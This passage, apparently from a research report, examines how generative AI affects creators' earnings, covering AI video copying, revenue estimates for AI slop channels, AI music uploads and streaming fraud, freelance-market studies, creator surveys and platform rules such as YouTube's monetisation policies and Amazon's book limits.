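Creators also run several accounts at once, sometimes dozens, for viewers in different countries. They call this an "account matrix". One method is to take a popular video from Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China, mute it, add AI narration in another language, and post it on TikTok. Many of these copies get hundreds of thousands of views despite clumsy dubbing and subtitles full of mistakes. The copies take little effort to make, but they may be only AI-assisted, because somebody else made the pictures.

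Networks of accounts can also use AI to spread false news, which can do more harm than videos of dancing pets. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated group of channels with AI-generated presenters, computer-written scripts and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one channel claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Advertising that pays by the view also funds false news unless the platform intervenes.

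Tang and her colleagues call people who work this way "operators" or "post-creators", and their skill "operational mastery". Operators depend on knowing how platforms, algorithms and production systems work, rather than on a recognisable personality as influencers do. Tang says creativity "doesn't disappear, but shifts towards knowing how to test, experiment, and optimise". An operator may therefore work long weeks while spending very little time on any single video.

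### How well copies do

Chowdhury and Chang (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, measured how often the same material reappears. They searched Instagram for "anime" and "world cup" and collected 2,021 posts from between April and August 2026, which had about 490 million views in total. Most showed footballers as anime-style characters. The researchers checked 100 of the videos at random, and all were AI-generated.

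Chowdhury and Chang then used software to compare the faces in 1,548 of the videos. About half of these (772) belonged to groups that shared visual material, and more than half of the groups included videos from several accounts. Relative to the size of the account's audience, later appearances of the same material drew less engagement than the first. Chowdhury and Chang can't say who copied whom, because the earliest post in their collection may be a copy.

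Copying can pay well even when each copy gets few views. If an original takes an hour to make, and a copy takes one minute but draws a quarter of the views, the copy earns 15 times as much per minute. It may also take viewers from the original. Instagram announced in 2024 that its recommendations would favour the original over copies it recognises as identical. This should make exact copies less profitable, but it doesn't help creators when others use AI to remake their ideas with slightly different pictures.

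### Selling the method

Tang and Wikström interviewed Xiaonan, who started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. In a live-streamed lesson to more than 1,000 viewers, he said he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in July 2024. He also charged people to join a chat group where he shared his prompts, headlines and hashtags, and he sold classes with two partners.

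Xiaonan's earnings are hard to check. PPC Land reports that TikTok's Creator Fund pays between 2 and 4 cents per 1,000 views, so earning $5,500 in a month would take between 138 and 275 million views. By then TikTok had replaced that fund in several countries with a programme that pays much more for videos longer than a minute, so he may well have earned the money with far fewer views. But he announced the figure while teaching a method that he was also selling.

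Selling lessons is a steadier business than making videos. PPC Land mentions a $17.99 course on making viral AI cat videos. If 50 of 1,000 viewers bought it, the seller would take in about $900, even if none of the buyers made a viral video. Sellers also have more reason to reveal a format once it has stopped earning much, since every buyer is a new competitor.

Many of Xiaonan's students were housewives, unemployed people and college students. One creator told the researchers that some of them also drove for Uber or sold goods in the street. Another, a stay-at-home mother, found the work more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food, and could do it at any time with just a phone. People in this position may reasonably accept low or uncertain pay.

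No one knows how many people who make AI videos earn nothing. Journalists look for people with viral videos, and those who teach others to make them advertise their best months, which can greatly inflate the apparent hourly return. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 60 hours on AI videos in a month, and ten of them earn $5,500 each while the rest earn nothing. The ten earn about $92 an hour, but the average for the whole group is 92 cents. A reporter who interviewed only the ten could describe each of them accurately and still give readers a figure 100 times the group's average.

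### The estimate of $117 million a year

The most widely quoted total for YouTube comes from Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. Its staff went through the 100 top trending channels in every country by hand for the *AI Slop Report* and picked out those they considered "AI slop", which they defined as careless, low-quality content made to farm views or sway opinion. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that they picked out 278 of 15,000 channels, with 63 billion views and estimated revenue of $117 million a year.

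Kapwing took its revenue estimates from Social Blade, a site that tracks channels' statistics and multiplies their views by assumed advertising rates. Social Blade gives a range for each channel, and Kapwing used the midpoint. Kapwing didn't see any payments, and its report says only that the channels may be making such sums "if they're monetizing their views".

Dividing $117 million by 63 billion views gives $1.86 per 1,000 views. At Social Blade's usual range of $0.25 to $4, the same views would earn between about $16 million and $252 million. Garilao's channel allows a rough check, because NPR reported his earnings in his best month and his total of nearly 500 million views.

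| Assumed revenue per 1,000 views | The 278 channels | Garilao's channel | Time he would need at $9,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $16 million | $125,000 | 1.2 years |
| $1.86 | $117 million | $930,000 | 8.6 years |
| $4.00 | $252 million | $2 million | 18.5 years |

Garilao can't have spent 8.6 years making these videos, because the tools he uses are far newer. The $1.86 figure is several times too high for his channel, and the bottom of the range fits much better, unless YouTube paid him for only a small part of his views. We can't infer much about 278 other channels from this one. Some of them may post longer videos, which usually earn more per view, or have more viewers in rich countries. But the true total could easily be a small fraction of $117 million.

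Net Influencer reports that the 16 channels that later lost their videos had 4.72 billion views and, by Kapwing's estimate, earned $9.8 million a year. That is about $2.08 per 1,000 views. The estimate seems to rest on the same assumption, so it doesn't settle the question.

The figures also leave out other income, such as commissions on sales. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals, appears to link to an online shop that pays for referrals. It has about as many views as the most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, which features a realistic monkey and had 2.07 billion views. But Three Minutes Wisdom posted 140 videos and Bandar Apna Dost more than 500. The South Korean channel therefore averaged more than three times as many views per video, which suggests that even at the top of this market, making more videos isn't the only way to earn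 more.

Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and counted 104 AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts it was shown. The count covers one new account's feed on one occasion, before YouTube had any data on the viewer's tastes, but the Daily Dot's headline presented it as 20 per cent of all YouTube videos.

### Half the uploads, little of the listening

Platform figures are better for music because the French streaming service Deezer has run its own AI detector since January 2025. The latest figures come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published on Deezer's own news site in October. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of the streams they received in 2025 were fraudulent.

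AI's share of music uploads is still rising, but it has passed 50 per cent only on peak days. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported almost 75,000 AI tracks a day in April, which implies about 95,000 other tracks a day. If the number of other tracks has stayed the same, 90,000 AI tracks would be just under half of uploads on an average day.

AI music makes up a smaller share of listening than of uploads, mainly because new tracks compete with everything released before them. Suppose this year's tracks get 10 per cent of all streams. If half of them are AI-generated and each is as popular as the others, AI gets 5 per cent of streams. If each AI track gets a fifth as many plays as another new track, AI's share falls to 1.7 per cent. Many AI tracks probably get no plays, and Deezer announced in July that it would remove those that nobody had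 streamed for six months.

In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer instead says that listening is low because the company keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. This must make some difference, and AI tracks may do better on services that recommend them. But the example shows that their share could be just as low without that rule.

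Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, provides some evidence about other services. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, about 57 per cent already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of music streaming users thought their playlists had none.

However, one AI track in a large collection is weak evidence of how much AI music somebody plays. Some of these tracks may also be human-made tracks flagged by mistake. Deezer says that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. At close to that rate, a person with 1,000 human-made tracks would have up to a 10 per cent chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. Such errors could account for some of the 57 per cent, but not most of it.

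Interest in AI music is falling, but poor sound doesn't seem to be the reason. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate in which some people's opinion of AI music turned from positive to negative between May and November. About a third were indifferent to it. In Deezer's 2025 survey, people heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97 per cent couldn't tell which were which.

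### Streams without listeners

Streaming fraud differs from ordinary competition because nobody has to like the music, or even hear it. A fraudster uploads tracks, uses bots (automated accounts) to play them, and collects a share of the pooled royalties. Suppose a service has $1 million to divide among 10 million genuine streams, so each earns 10 cents. If bots add another million streams that the service doesn't notice, the fraudster receives about $91,000, and the payment for each genuine stream falls to about 9.1 cents.

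AI helps people who use bots to collect streaming royalties because it supplies a huge number of different tracks. A million plays of one song by an unknown artist would look suspicious, but might not if they were spread across 10,000 songs. Making the songs better would be wasted effort, since bots play them regardless of quality. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties.

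The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the central risk is how abundance changes incentives, rather than abundance itself. Deezer's figures can be used to roughly compare the two problems. Fraud made up 8 per cent of all streams on Deezer in 2025. The table applies that rate, and the 85 per cent rate for AI tracks, to 10,000 streams.

| Out of 10,000 streams | If AI tracks get 1% | If AI tracks get 3% |
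|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent streams of AI tracks | 85 | 255 |
| Genuine streams of AI tracks | 15 | 45 |
| Fraudulent streams of all tracks | 800 | 800 |
| AI share of fraudulent streams | 11% | 32% |
| AI share of genuine streams | 0.16% | 0.49% |

So at least two thirds of the fraud involved tracks that weren't fully AI-generated. The calculation combines fraud rates from 2025 with a share of streams from 2026, and it covers only the fraud that Deezer caught.

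Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks primarily to commit fraud. The 85 per cent figure doesn't establish that, because it measures the share of AI-track streams that are fraudulent, not the share of tracks or uploaders. If bots played ten tracks 85 times each, and 990 other tracks had 150 genuine plays between them, 85 per cent of the streams would be fraudulent but only 1 per cent of the tracks. The other 990 might come from hobbyists or hopeful people who earn almost nothing. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies to reduce fraud, so it benefits if they take the problem seriously.

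A streaming service can undo the damage to musicians from fraud it detects. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties, so they don't reduce other artists' pay. If it had counted them, the fraudulent 8 per cent would have cost other artists about $80 of every $1,000 in royalties. But Deezer does count genuine plays of AI tracks, because somebody chose to listen, and these cost other artists between $1.60 and $4.90 of every $1,000.

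Forecasts for the industry are much worse. A study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, an international body representing royalty societies for songwriters and other creators, estimated that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. AI tracks' share of genuine listening on Deezer would have to grow at least 50-fold before that listening earned them a quarter of the platform's royalties.

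## What surveys and freelance records show about creative workers' income and tasks

Many creative workers earn most of their income from commissions, and counts of uploads, sales or streams don't include the commissions they fail to get. Records from freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post jobs and freelancers apply, are more useful because they show who got the work.

### The first year after ChatGPT

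*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compared writers and editors with freelancers in less affected occupations after ChatGPT came out, and did the same for designers and artists after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted job posts, using jobs that need more manual work as the comparison group. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than three million posts into groups of similar skills. It judged that ChatGPT could replace 12 of these groups, including some kinds of writing and translation, and would not affect 45 others. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators with freelancers in construction design.

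| Study | Type of work | Measure | Change relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Writing and editing | Jobs per freelancer | −2% |
| | | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Design, image editing and art | Jobs per freelancer | −2.1% |
| | | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing and coding | Job posts | −21% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Image creation | Job posts | −17% |
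| Teutloff and colleagues | 12 replaceable groups of skills | Job posts | −25% |
| *AI and Jobs* | Translation | Earnings per freelancer | −29.7% |

The 2 per cent fall in writing jobs looks mild partly because of how Hui and colleagues calculated it. Most freelancers in their data got no new job in a typical month, and the formula they used to handle these zeros understates percentage changes when the numbers are small. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work got 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these figures suggest writing jobs fell by about 14 per cent, which is closer to what the other studies found.

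The 25 per cent figure also needs care, because most of the estimated loss is growth that did not happen. Posts for replaceable skills fell by only 7 per cent, while the comparison implies that posts for unaffected skills grew by about a quarter. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that posts for writing and translation would otherwise have grown as fast as those for unaffected skills.

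Clients cut back most on small, routine jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found that the fall in demand was concentrated in jobs lasting up to three weeks, and that posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 per cent. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that Demirci and colleagues found a 30 per cent fall in demand for writing alone.

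Studies of AI's effect on freelance image work have different results, but they don't really conflict because they measured the effects of different tools. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes an early Upwork study that found fewer job posts for writing and coding after the release of ChatGPT, which at first produced only text, but no such effect for image work. The studies that found a fall in image work started from the release of image generators.

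### Freelance work up to 2026

All those results are about the tools of 2022 and 2023, but the decline has continued. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, took 49,610 people who had at least one Upwork contract in 2022 and followed them until March 2026. They scored each kind of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone do in half the time. Legal translation scored 0.80 and photography 0.02.

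After ChatGPT came out, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 per cent relative to unexposed ones, and the gap was nearly 10 per cent in the last year of the data. These figures are probably too low, because more than half of the quarterly contract counts were zero and the formula again understates changes in small numbers. The scores also leave out image and music generators, so photographers and music producers count as almost unaffected. If they lost work too, writers and translators lost more than the comparison shows.

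Hui and colleagues found no sign that higher past earnings, client ratings or hourly rates protected freelancers from losses, and the most successful may even have lost more. Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers with strong profiles still got more contracts than those with weak ones. By the last year of the data, however, their lead had narrowed by about 10 per cent more in the categories most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. If a strong profile used to bring in twice as many contracts as a weak one, it would now bring in roughly 1.8 times as many.

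Clients in exposed categories also moved towards cheaper freelancers, though this shift is statistically clear only in the last year. Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts, not income, and had each freelancer's hourly rate only as of March 2026, so they can't tell whether freelancers cut their rates.

When a good record brings freelancers less reward, one of their reasons to work carefully becomes weaker. A copywriter might spend two unpaid hours improving an article because a good review will bring in later jobs. If clients care less about reviews and more about price, the copywriter earns less from those two hours.

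Client spending shows a similar pattern. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used records from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, and found that more than half of the firms that had hired through freelance sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on these sites most, each dollar cut from freelance spending was accompanied by about 3 cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

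The 3 cents doesn't include the wages of the employee who now writes the prompts and checks the results, and some firms may have hired staff or dropped the work altogether. Firms that relied less heavily on freelancers spent about 30 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The records also cover all freelance work, including programming.

### What clients order now

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with the jobs clients post on Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers work well together. But their figures are the most recent on what clients want, and some are unfavourable to freelancers.

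| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writing is also the most common use of ChatGPT, making up 14 per cent of the conversations in the sample. Video and animation made up 1 per cent. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 either lost share where ChatGPT use was high or gained share where it was low. The other 20 did the opposite, so clients doing the work themselves can't fully explain the changes.

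Between early 2023 and late 2025, video's share of posts on Upwork grew by about a third, but the total number of posts fell, so the number of video jobs may not have grown. If the total fell by 25 per cent, for example, video makers would have had about as many jobs as before.

Job posts that involve AI offer fixed-price budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts for the same kind of work in the same month. They also ask for slightly more tasks, in less common combinations. Nobody knows how many hours the work takes. Upwork's figures for 2025 do include hourly pay, and they show freelancers doing AI work earning over 40 per cent more per hour than others, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). But Upwork told Axios that the people who earned more usually had experience in their field already, so they might have charged more even without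 AI.

Average pay per job can also rise because low-paid jobs disappear. Suppose clients order six short articles at $50 each and four long ones at $300, an average of $150. If they start using ChatGPT to write four of the short ones, the average rises to about $217, although no article pays more and writers as a group have lost $200. This could explain much of Demirci and colleagues' finding that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. It also applies to the growth in Upwork contracts worth more than $1,000, which Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* presents as evidence that many freelancers are thriving.

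### American artists' hours and earnings

Freelance sites cover only part of creative work. The economist Christos Makridis used American government surveys and employment statistics, which also cover staff jobs, to compare artistic occupations that language models could help with a lot with those they could help with only a little. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis rates the potential for such help at 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

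Up to 2024, earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't fall relative to the others, and may have risen slightly. Employment grew somewhat more slowly in some of them in 2023. Hours changed more clearly, rising from 2022 and staying higher through 2024.

More hours for about the same money would mean lower pay per hour. In an invented example, if an artist's hours rose by 5 per cent and earnings by 1 per cent, hourly pay would fall by nearly 4 per cent. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Association for Cultural Economics International), Makridis suggests that AI may lead artists to try more versions and coordinate more with others before pay catches up, which would be the opposite of low-effort work. But artists might equally be working longer to make up for lower rates, and average hours and earnings would look the same in either case.

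Artists who used AI earned slightly more in a separate panel survey, but Makridis said in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that "the standard errors were high", so the difference could be due to chance. The averages also leave out anyone who gave up art for other work, so they can stay steady if low earners leave first.

### What creators report

Surveys can ask about lost commissions directly, but the results depend heavily on who answers.

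*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional visual artists, carried out between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited the artists mostly through social media and checked their portfolios or other evidence. Of those who answered, 54 per cent said AI had reduced their income and 85 per cent never used it in their work. But 99 per cent disliked generative AI, and the researchers warn that a survey about its effects at work attracts people with strong negative views.

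One result less exposed to this problem is that a third of the artists said clients or employers now expected work sooner. Since only about 15 per cent ever used AI, at least 18 per cent of the artists must have faced this expectation without using it. Clients who have seen AI produce a picture in a minute may expect all artists to work faster.

In a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional association that was lobbying Parliament over AI at the time, 58 per cent of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI (PetaPixel, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, 2026). About 600 of an estimated 3,000 members replied (Schonauer, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI, Says Survey*, 2026). If none of the other members had lost work, the true share of members would be 12 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 92 per cent.

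The share was also 58 per cent in 2025, but the average reported loss had more than doubled, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*. Photographers may be losing bigger jobs, or a few very large losses may have raised the average.

The University of Cambridge surveyed 332 British novelists and other people who work with fiction. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* says they took part anonymously, which may have made them franker about using AI. SocPortal's *One in two British novelists believe AI could completely replace writers* reports that 39 per cent had already lost income to AI and 33 per cent used it, mostly for tasks other than writing itself. Some of the lost income was from copywriting and translation, which many novelists do to support themselves.

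Other surveys find much wider use. Self-Publishing Advice, a website for authors, describes one in which 61 per cent of writers used AI. Of these, 92 per cent said it made them more productive and 59 per cent thought it improved their work. People who found AI useless have presumably stopped using it, so they aren't counted among the users. Being more productive also doesn't mean earning more per hour if prices fall.

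The recent surveys that include video makers and musicians come from companies with a stake in the results. *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting* (Mercante, 2026) cites a November 2025 poll by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy in which 87 per cent of creators had increased their use of AI over the past year. Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* describes Uppbeat's survey of 1,792 creative professionals; Uppbeat supplies music and other material to creators. Nearly 60 per cent were willing to use AI in their work, but only 6.7 per cent found fully AI-generated content acceptable. Neither result measures income or time saved, and people who disapprove of AI-generated content may still make it if it pays.

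Some older or weaker survey results are often cited alongside these. In January 2024, the Society of Authors surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26 per cent of the illustrators who replied and 36 per cent of the translators had lost work to AI. Those who had lost work had more reason to reply, and the society also campaigns on AI. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025), which the Australian Society of Authors supported, found that most respondents thought AI might displace their income. This finding reflects what worried people expect and doesn't measure what they have lost.

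### Four ways creative work could change

There is evidence that some freelancers leave particular sites, though they may find clients elsewhere. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study in which falling demand led some freelancers to withdraw from a platform. Teutloff and colleagues cite another, in which weaker designers left a crowdsourcing site while stronger ones moved to more complex tasks. American employment figures up to 2024 don't clearly show people leaving artistic occupations.

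The best evidence that creators are making more pieces comes from book releases and from people who mass-produce videos. These creators can publish without waiting for a client. Orders for commissioned writing and images have fallen. Many surveyed writers say they are more productive, but that could mean they finish the same work sooner.

**Editing and selecting AI output.** Chin and colleagues report that earlier Upwork research found growing demand for complex work that includes reviewing and correcting AI output. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey described having to start from AI pictures that clients sent. The data therefore give some support for a shift towards this kind of work, but the size of the shift is unclear because Chin and colleagues' category of AI-related jobs also includes building chatbots and making videos with AI.

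In Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, 57.6 per cent of American photo professionals reported substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting things from backgrounds, a task Adobe sells software for. These photographers still take the picture and use AI for some of the retouching, whereas an illustrator who corrects AI pictures no longer draws the original. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) warns that freelancers who mostly check AI output could lose their skills, and that falling pay leaves them less time to learn new ones. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

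**Relying on a known person or live presence** has the least support. Dancers and actors have low exposure scores because software can't do much of their work, but the scores don't show that anybody has moved into live performance. A few artists told Jiang and colleagues that customers now sought them out for handmade work. Siddiq and Zhang's results are discouraging for people who hope to rely on their name, though good ratings on Upwork aren't the same as having fans.

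### Pay per hour or a change in demand?

An illustrator may have switched from $200 drawings to quick AI-assisted pictures because the pictures pay better per hour, or because nobody orders the drawings any more. Income records would look much the same in both cases.

Job posts help separate the two explanations, because clients write them before any freelancer decides how to do the work. The fall in posts for writing and images is strong evidence that clients changed what they were buying. Few illustrators and translators seem to have switched to AI at a client's request, at least early on. In the Society of Authors' survey, only 5 per cent of illustrators and 8 per cent of translators had used AI because a publisher or client asked them to.

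The two causes also affect each other, since clients can use the same tools. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. If a client's employee earns $40 an hour and could do the same, a passable logo costs the client about $10 in wages. A freelancer who takes 15 minutes and charges $10 also earns $40 an hour, but has little room to charge more, and the client may not bother to hire anyone. Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used AI, and 13 of those 21 said it was replacing human work.

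Job applications give a closer indication of what freelancers want. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and others, who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and applied for higher-value contracts. Freelancers who only wanted to finish as many low-paid jobs as possible would have done the reverse. But higher-value contracts may also take longer, and applications don't show how many hours freelancers expected to work.

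## What happens when platforms change the rules

The companies that run online shops, streaming services and video sites choose how they pay creators. Their rules can raise or lower what creators earn per hour by changing how much a piece earns, how many pieces one person can upload, how likely people are to see them, or how much time or money it takes to get a piece accepted.

Suppose an AI-generated song takes half an hour to make and earns $10, while a handmade song takes 20 hours and earns $300.

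| Rule | AI-generated song, pay per hour | Handmade song, pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20 | $15 |
| AI songs earn half as much per play | $10 | $15 |
| AI songs lose 80% of their plays because the service stops recommending them | $4 | $15 |
| Everyone spends an extra half-hour documenting how they made the song | $10 | $14.63 |
| Nobody can upload more than ten songs a week | $20, for five hours a week | $15 |

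The upload limit doesn't change the pay per song. Someone with 40 hours a week could have made 80 AI songs and earned $800, but now makes ten, earns $100 and has 35 hours left. Using those hours to make songs by hand brings the total to $625. The two rules aimed at AI songs work only if the service can tell which songs are AI-generated.

### YouTube's rules on repetitive videos

YouTube lets creators earn money from AI-generated videos only if they follow certain rules, as McClure (2026) explained in August in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. YouTube refuses to pay for three kinds of content. The first is generic or repetitive videos, such as those that repeatedly put the same characters in the same situation with the same outcome. The second is "off-putting" content, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress. The third is AI-generated "experts" who give advice on subjects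 like health, law or money.

Only the third rule depends on the use of AI. A series with recurring characters can still earn money if each episode has its own story. A video that uses AI to show a character its maker invented can too. The student with the cartoon kitten, who thinks up a new story for each clip, might pass, while an account that posts dozens of animals doing the same dance probably wouldn't. If a clip made from a template takes ten minutes and earns $5, it pays $30 an hour. Spending another hour writing a story for it cuts that to $4.29 an hour, unless the story brings in more viewers.

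YouTube's rules on repetitive content were in place before they drew publicity. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content", and it rewrote the guidance a year later. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that "our rules around content monetization have not changed". Any drop in repetitive videos since then would have to come from stricter enforcement or from creators understanding the rules better.

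Enforcement is hard because people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). If a reviewer spent one minute on each, YouTube would need about 42,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Reviewers instead judge a channel as a whole, and may look mainly at its most viewed videos, its newest videos and those with the most watch time. A channel that fails can lose all its income from YouTube, and its owner can't start another to get around the decision.

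How much this deters people depends on how quickly YouTube acts. Suppose a channel of template videos takes 100 unpaid hours to build up, then earns $1,000 a month for 40 hours' work.

| Months of pay before YouTube stops it | Return per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7 |
| 3 | $14 |
| 6 | $18 |
| 12 | $21 |
| YouTube never stops it | close to $25 |

A channel that lasts three months pays about as well as a $14-an-hour shop job, and one that lasts a year pays much better. YouTube can also keep earnings that it hasn't yet paid out. If it kept the last month's earnings, the three-month channel would pay only $9 an hour.

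Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* criticises YouTube for acting against AI slop channels only after it has recommended them and, in some cases, millions of people have watched them. It also describes a change that may help low-effort videos. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view of a longer video when playback starts, instead of after roughly 10 to 30 seconds. YouTube pays creators a share of advertising revenue, so a higher view count doesn't in itself earn them more, but it could make a channel look more popular to sponsors.

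### Removals and their effects

In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views between them, Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The 278 channels in Kapwing's AI slop report had 221 million subscribers, according to Dömös (2026) in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*. If all 16 belonged to that group, they accounted for 6 per cent of its channels, 7 per cent of its views and 16 per cent of its subscribers.

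The people behind those channels may have given up, started making better videos, or taken the same templates to TikTok. A count of closed channels can't show which, so the effect on their choices remains unmeasured.

The before-and-after evidence from picture sites is better, but it comes from sites that changed whether creators could use AI at all. The stock-image site started accepting AI images, and Graffiti Kingdom banned AI tools. Their results don't show how people respond when a site accepts AI but stops paying for repetitive work.

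### Royalties and recommendations for AI music

Music services have gone further than YouTube has with video. In August 2026, Spotify said it would put an "AI Persona" tag on the profiles of AI-generated artists and keep them out of its recommendations. Deezer already did much the same with AI tracks. TIDAL had stopped paying royalties on AI tracks by then and banned AI music in November, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

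Creative Bloq attributes the difference to how the companies make money. Spotify, Apple Music and TIDAL rely mainly on subscriptions, so an AI track's earnings come out of other artists' royalties, and the services need those artists in order to keep subscribers. A site funded by advertising can sell adverts on each additional video, even a mediocre one.

YouTube's newest rule fits this explanation. In December 2026, it began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the payouts it funds with subscriptions, so that more of the money goes to human artists (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). The same tracks keep their advertising revenue, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). The rule therefore excludes these tracks only from pooled subscription money, and not from advertising, where each play can bring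 in its own revenue.

The effect on hourly pay depends on how much of a song's income comes from subscriptions. If the AI song in the first table gets 60 per cent of its $10 from subscriptions, the rule cuts its pay from $20 an hour to $8, below the handmade song's $15. If it gets 20 per cent from subscriptions, it still pays $16 an hour.

The rule may also be easy to avoid. Boles (2026) explains in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* that the rule covers only tracks generated entirely by AI. Hutchinson expects questions about where YouTube will draw the line. If adding five minutes of live guitar were enough to make a song eligible, the AI song would take 35 minutes to make and pay about $17 an hour.

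Other companies try to stop AI songs before they reach streaming services. According to *The Great AI Music Sorting Has Begun in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026), Believe and TuneCore, which deliver independent musicians' songs to these services, block every track made with the AI music generator Suno. But Believe also works with Google to offer artists an approved AI tool, Flow Music. A musician therefore can't release a Suno song through Believe even after spending a week on it, but could presumably release a Flow Music song made in ten minutes.

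### Limits on the number of books

In 2023, Amazon introduced a limit of three new self-published books a day, or 1,095 a year. Krass gives the limit as ten a week, or 520 a year, so Amazon may have tightened it since. Both limits are far above the 200 or so novels Coral Hart published in her first year of using AI.

For an author who works 2,000 hours a year, the daily limit restricts output only if each book takes less than about 1 hour 50 minutes, and the weekly limit of ten only if each takes less than about 3 hours 50 minutes. An author who spends 45 minutes on each book could publish 2,667 a year without limits. The weekly limit would reduce that to 520 books, which would take 390 hours.

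How the author uses the other 1,610 hours affects quality. An author who can't publish any more books is in the same position as the illustrator with a single commission, and can spend longer on each one. A limit can therefore lead to more careful work, but only if it is low enough to reduce the number of books authors publish.

To affect Hart, Amazon would have to allow no more than about one book every two days, or 182 a year. That limit would not affect a novelist who writes 11 books a year. But a small publisher putting 300 older titles on Amazon would need 20 months to upload them, compared with 100 days at three a day. Any limit also fails if one person can open several accounts without Amazon noticing.

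### A bonus that needs no AI detector

A platform can also raise the pay for careful work without knowing who used AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a fixed bonus for every piece that earns more than a certain amount. AI tends to produce too much of some kinds of work and too little of others. Pieces of the scarcer kinds face less competition and earn more, so the bonus mostly goes to work that AI doesn't supply well.

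In the model, each creator makes one piece. Working by hand costs money but produces exactly what the creator intended. Using AI is free, but the creator has no control over which kind of piece comes out. Pay depends on how many people want that kind of work and how much of it there is:

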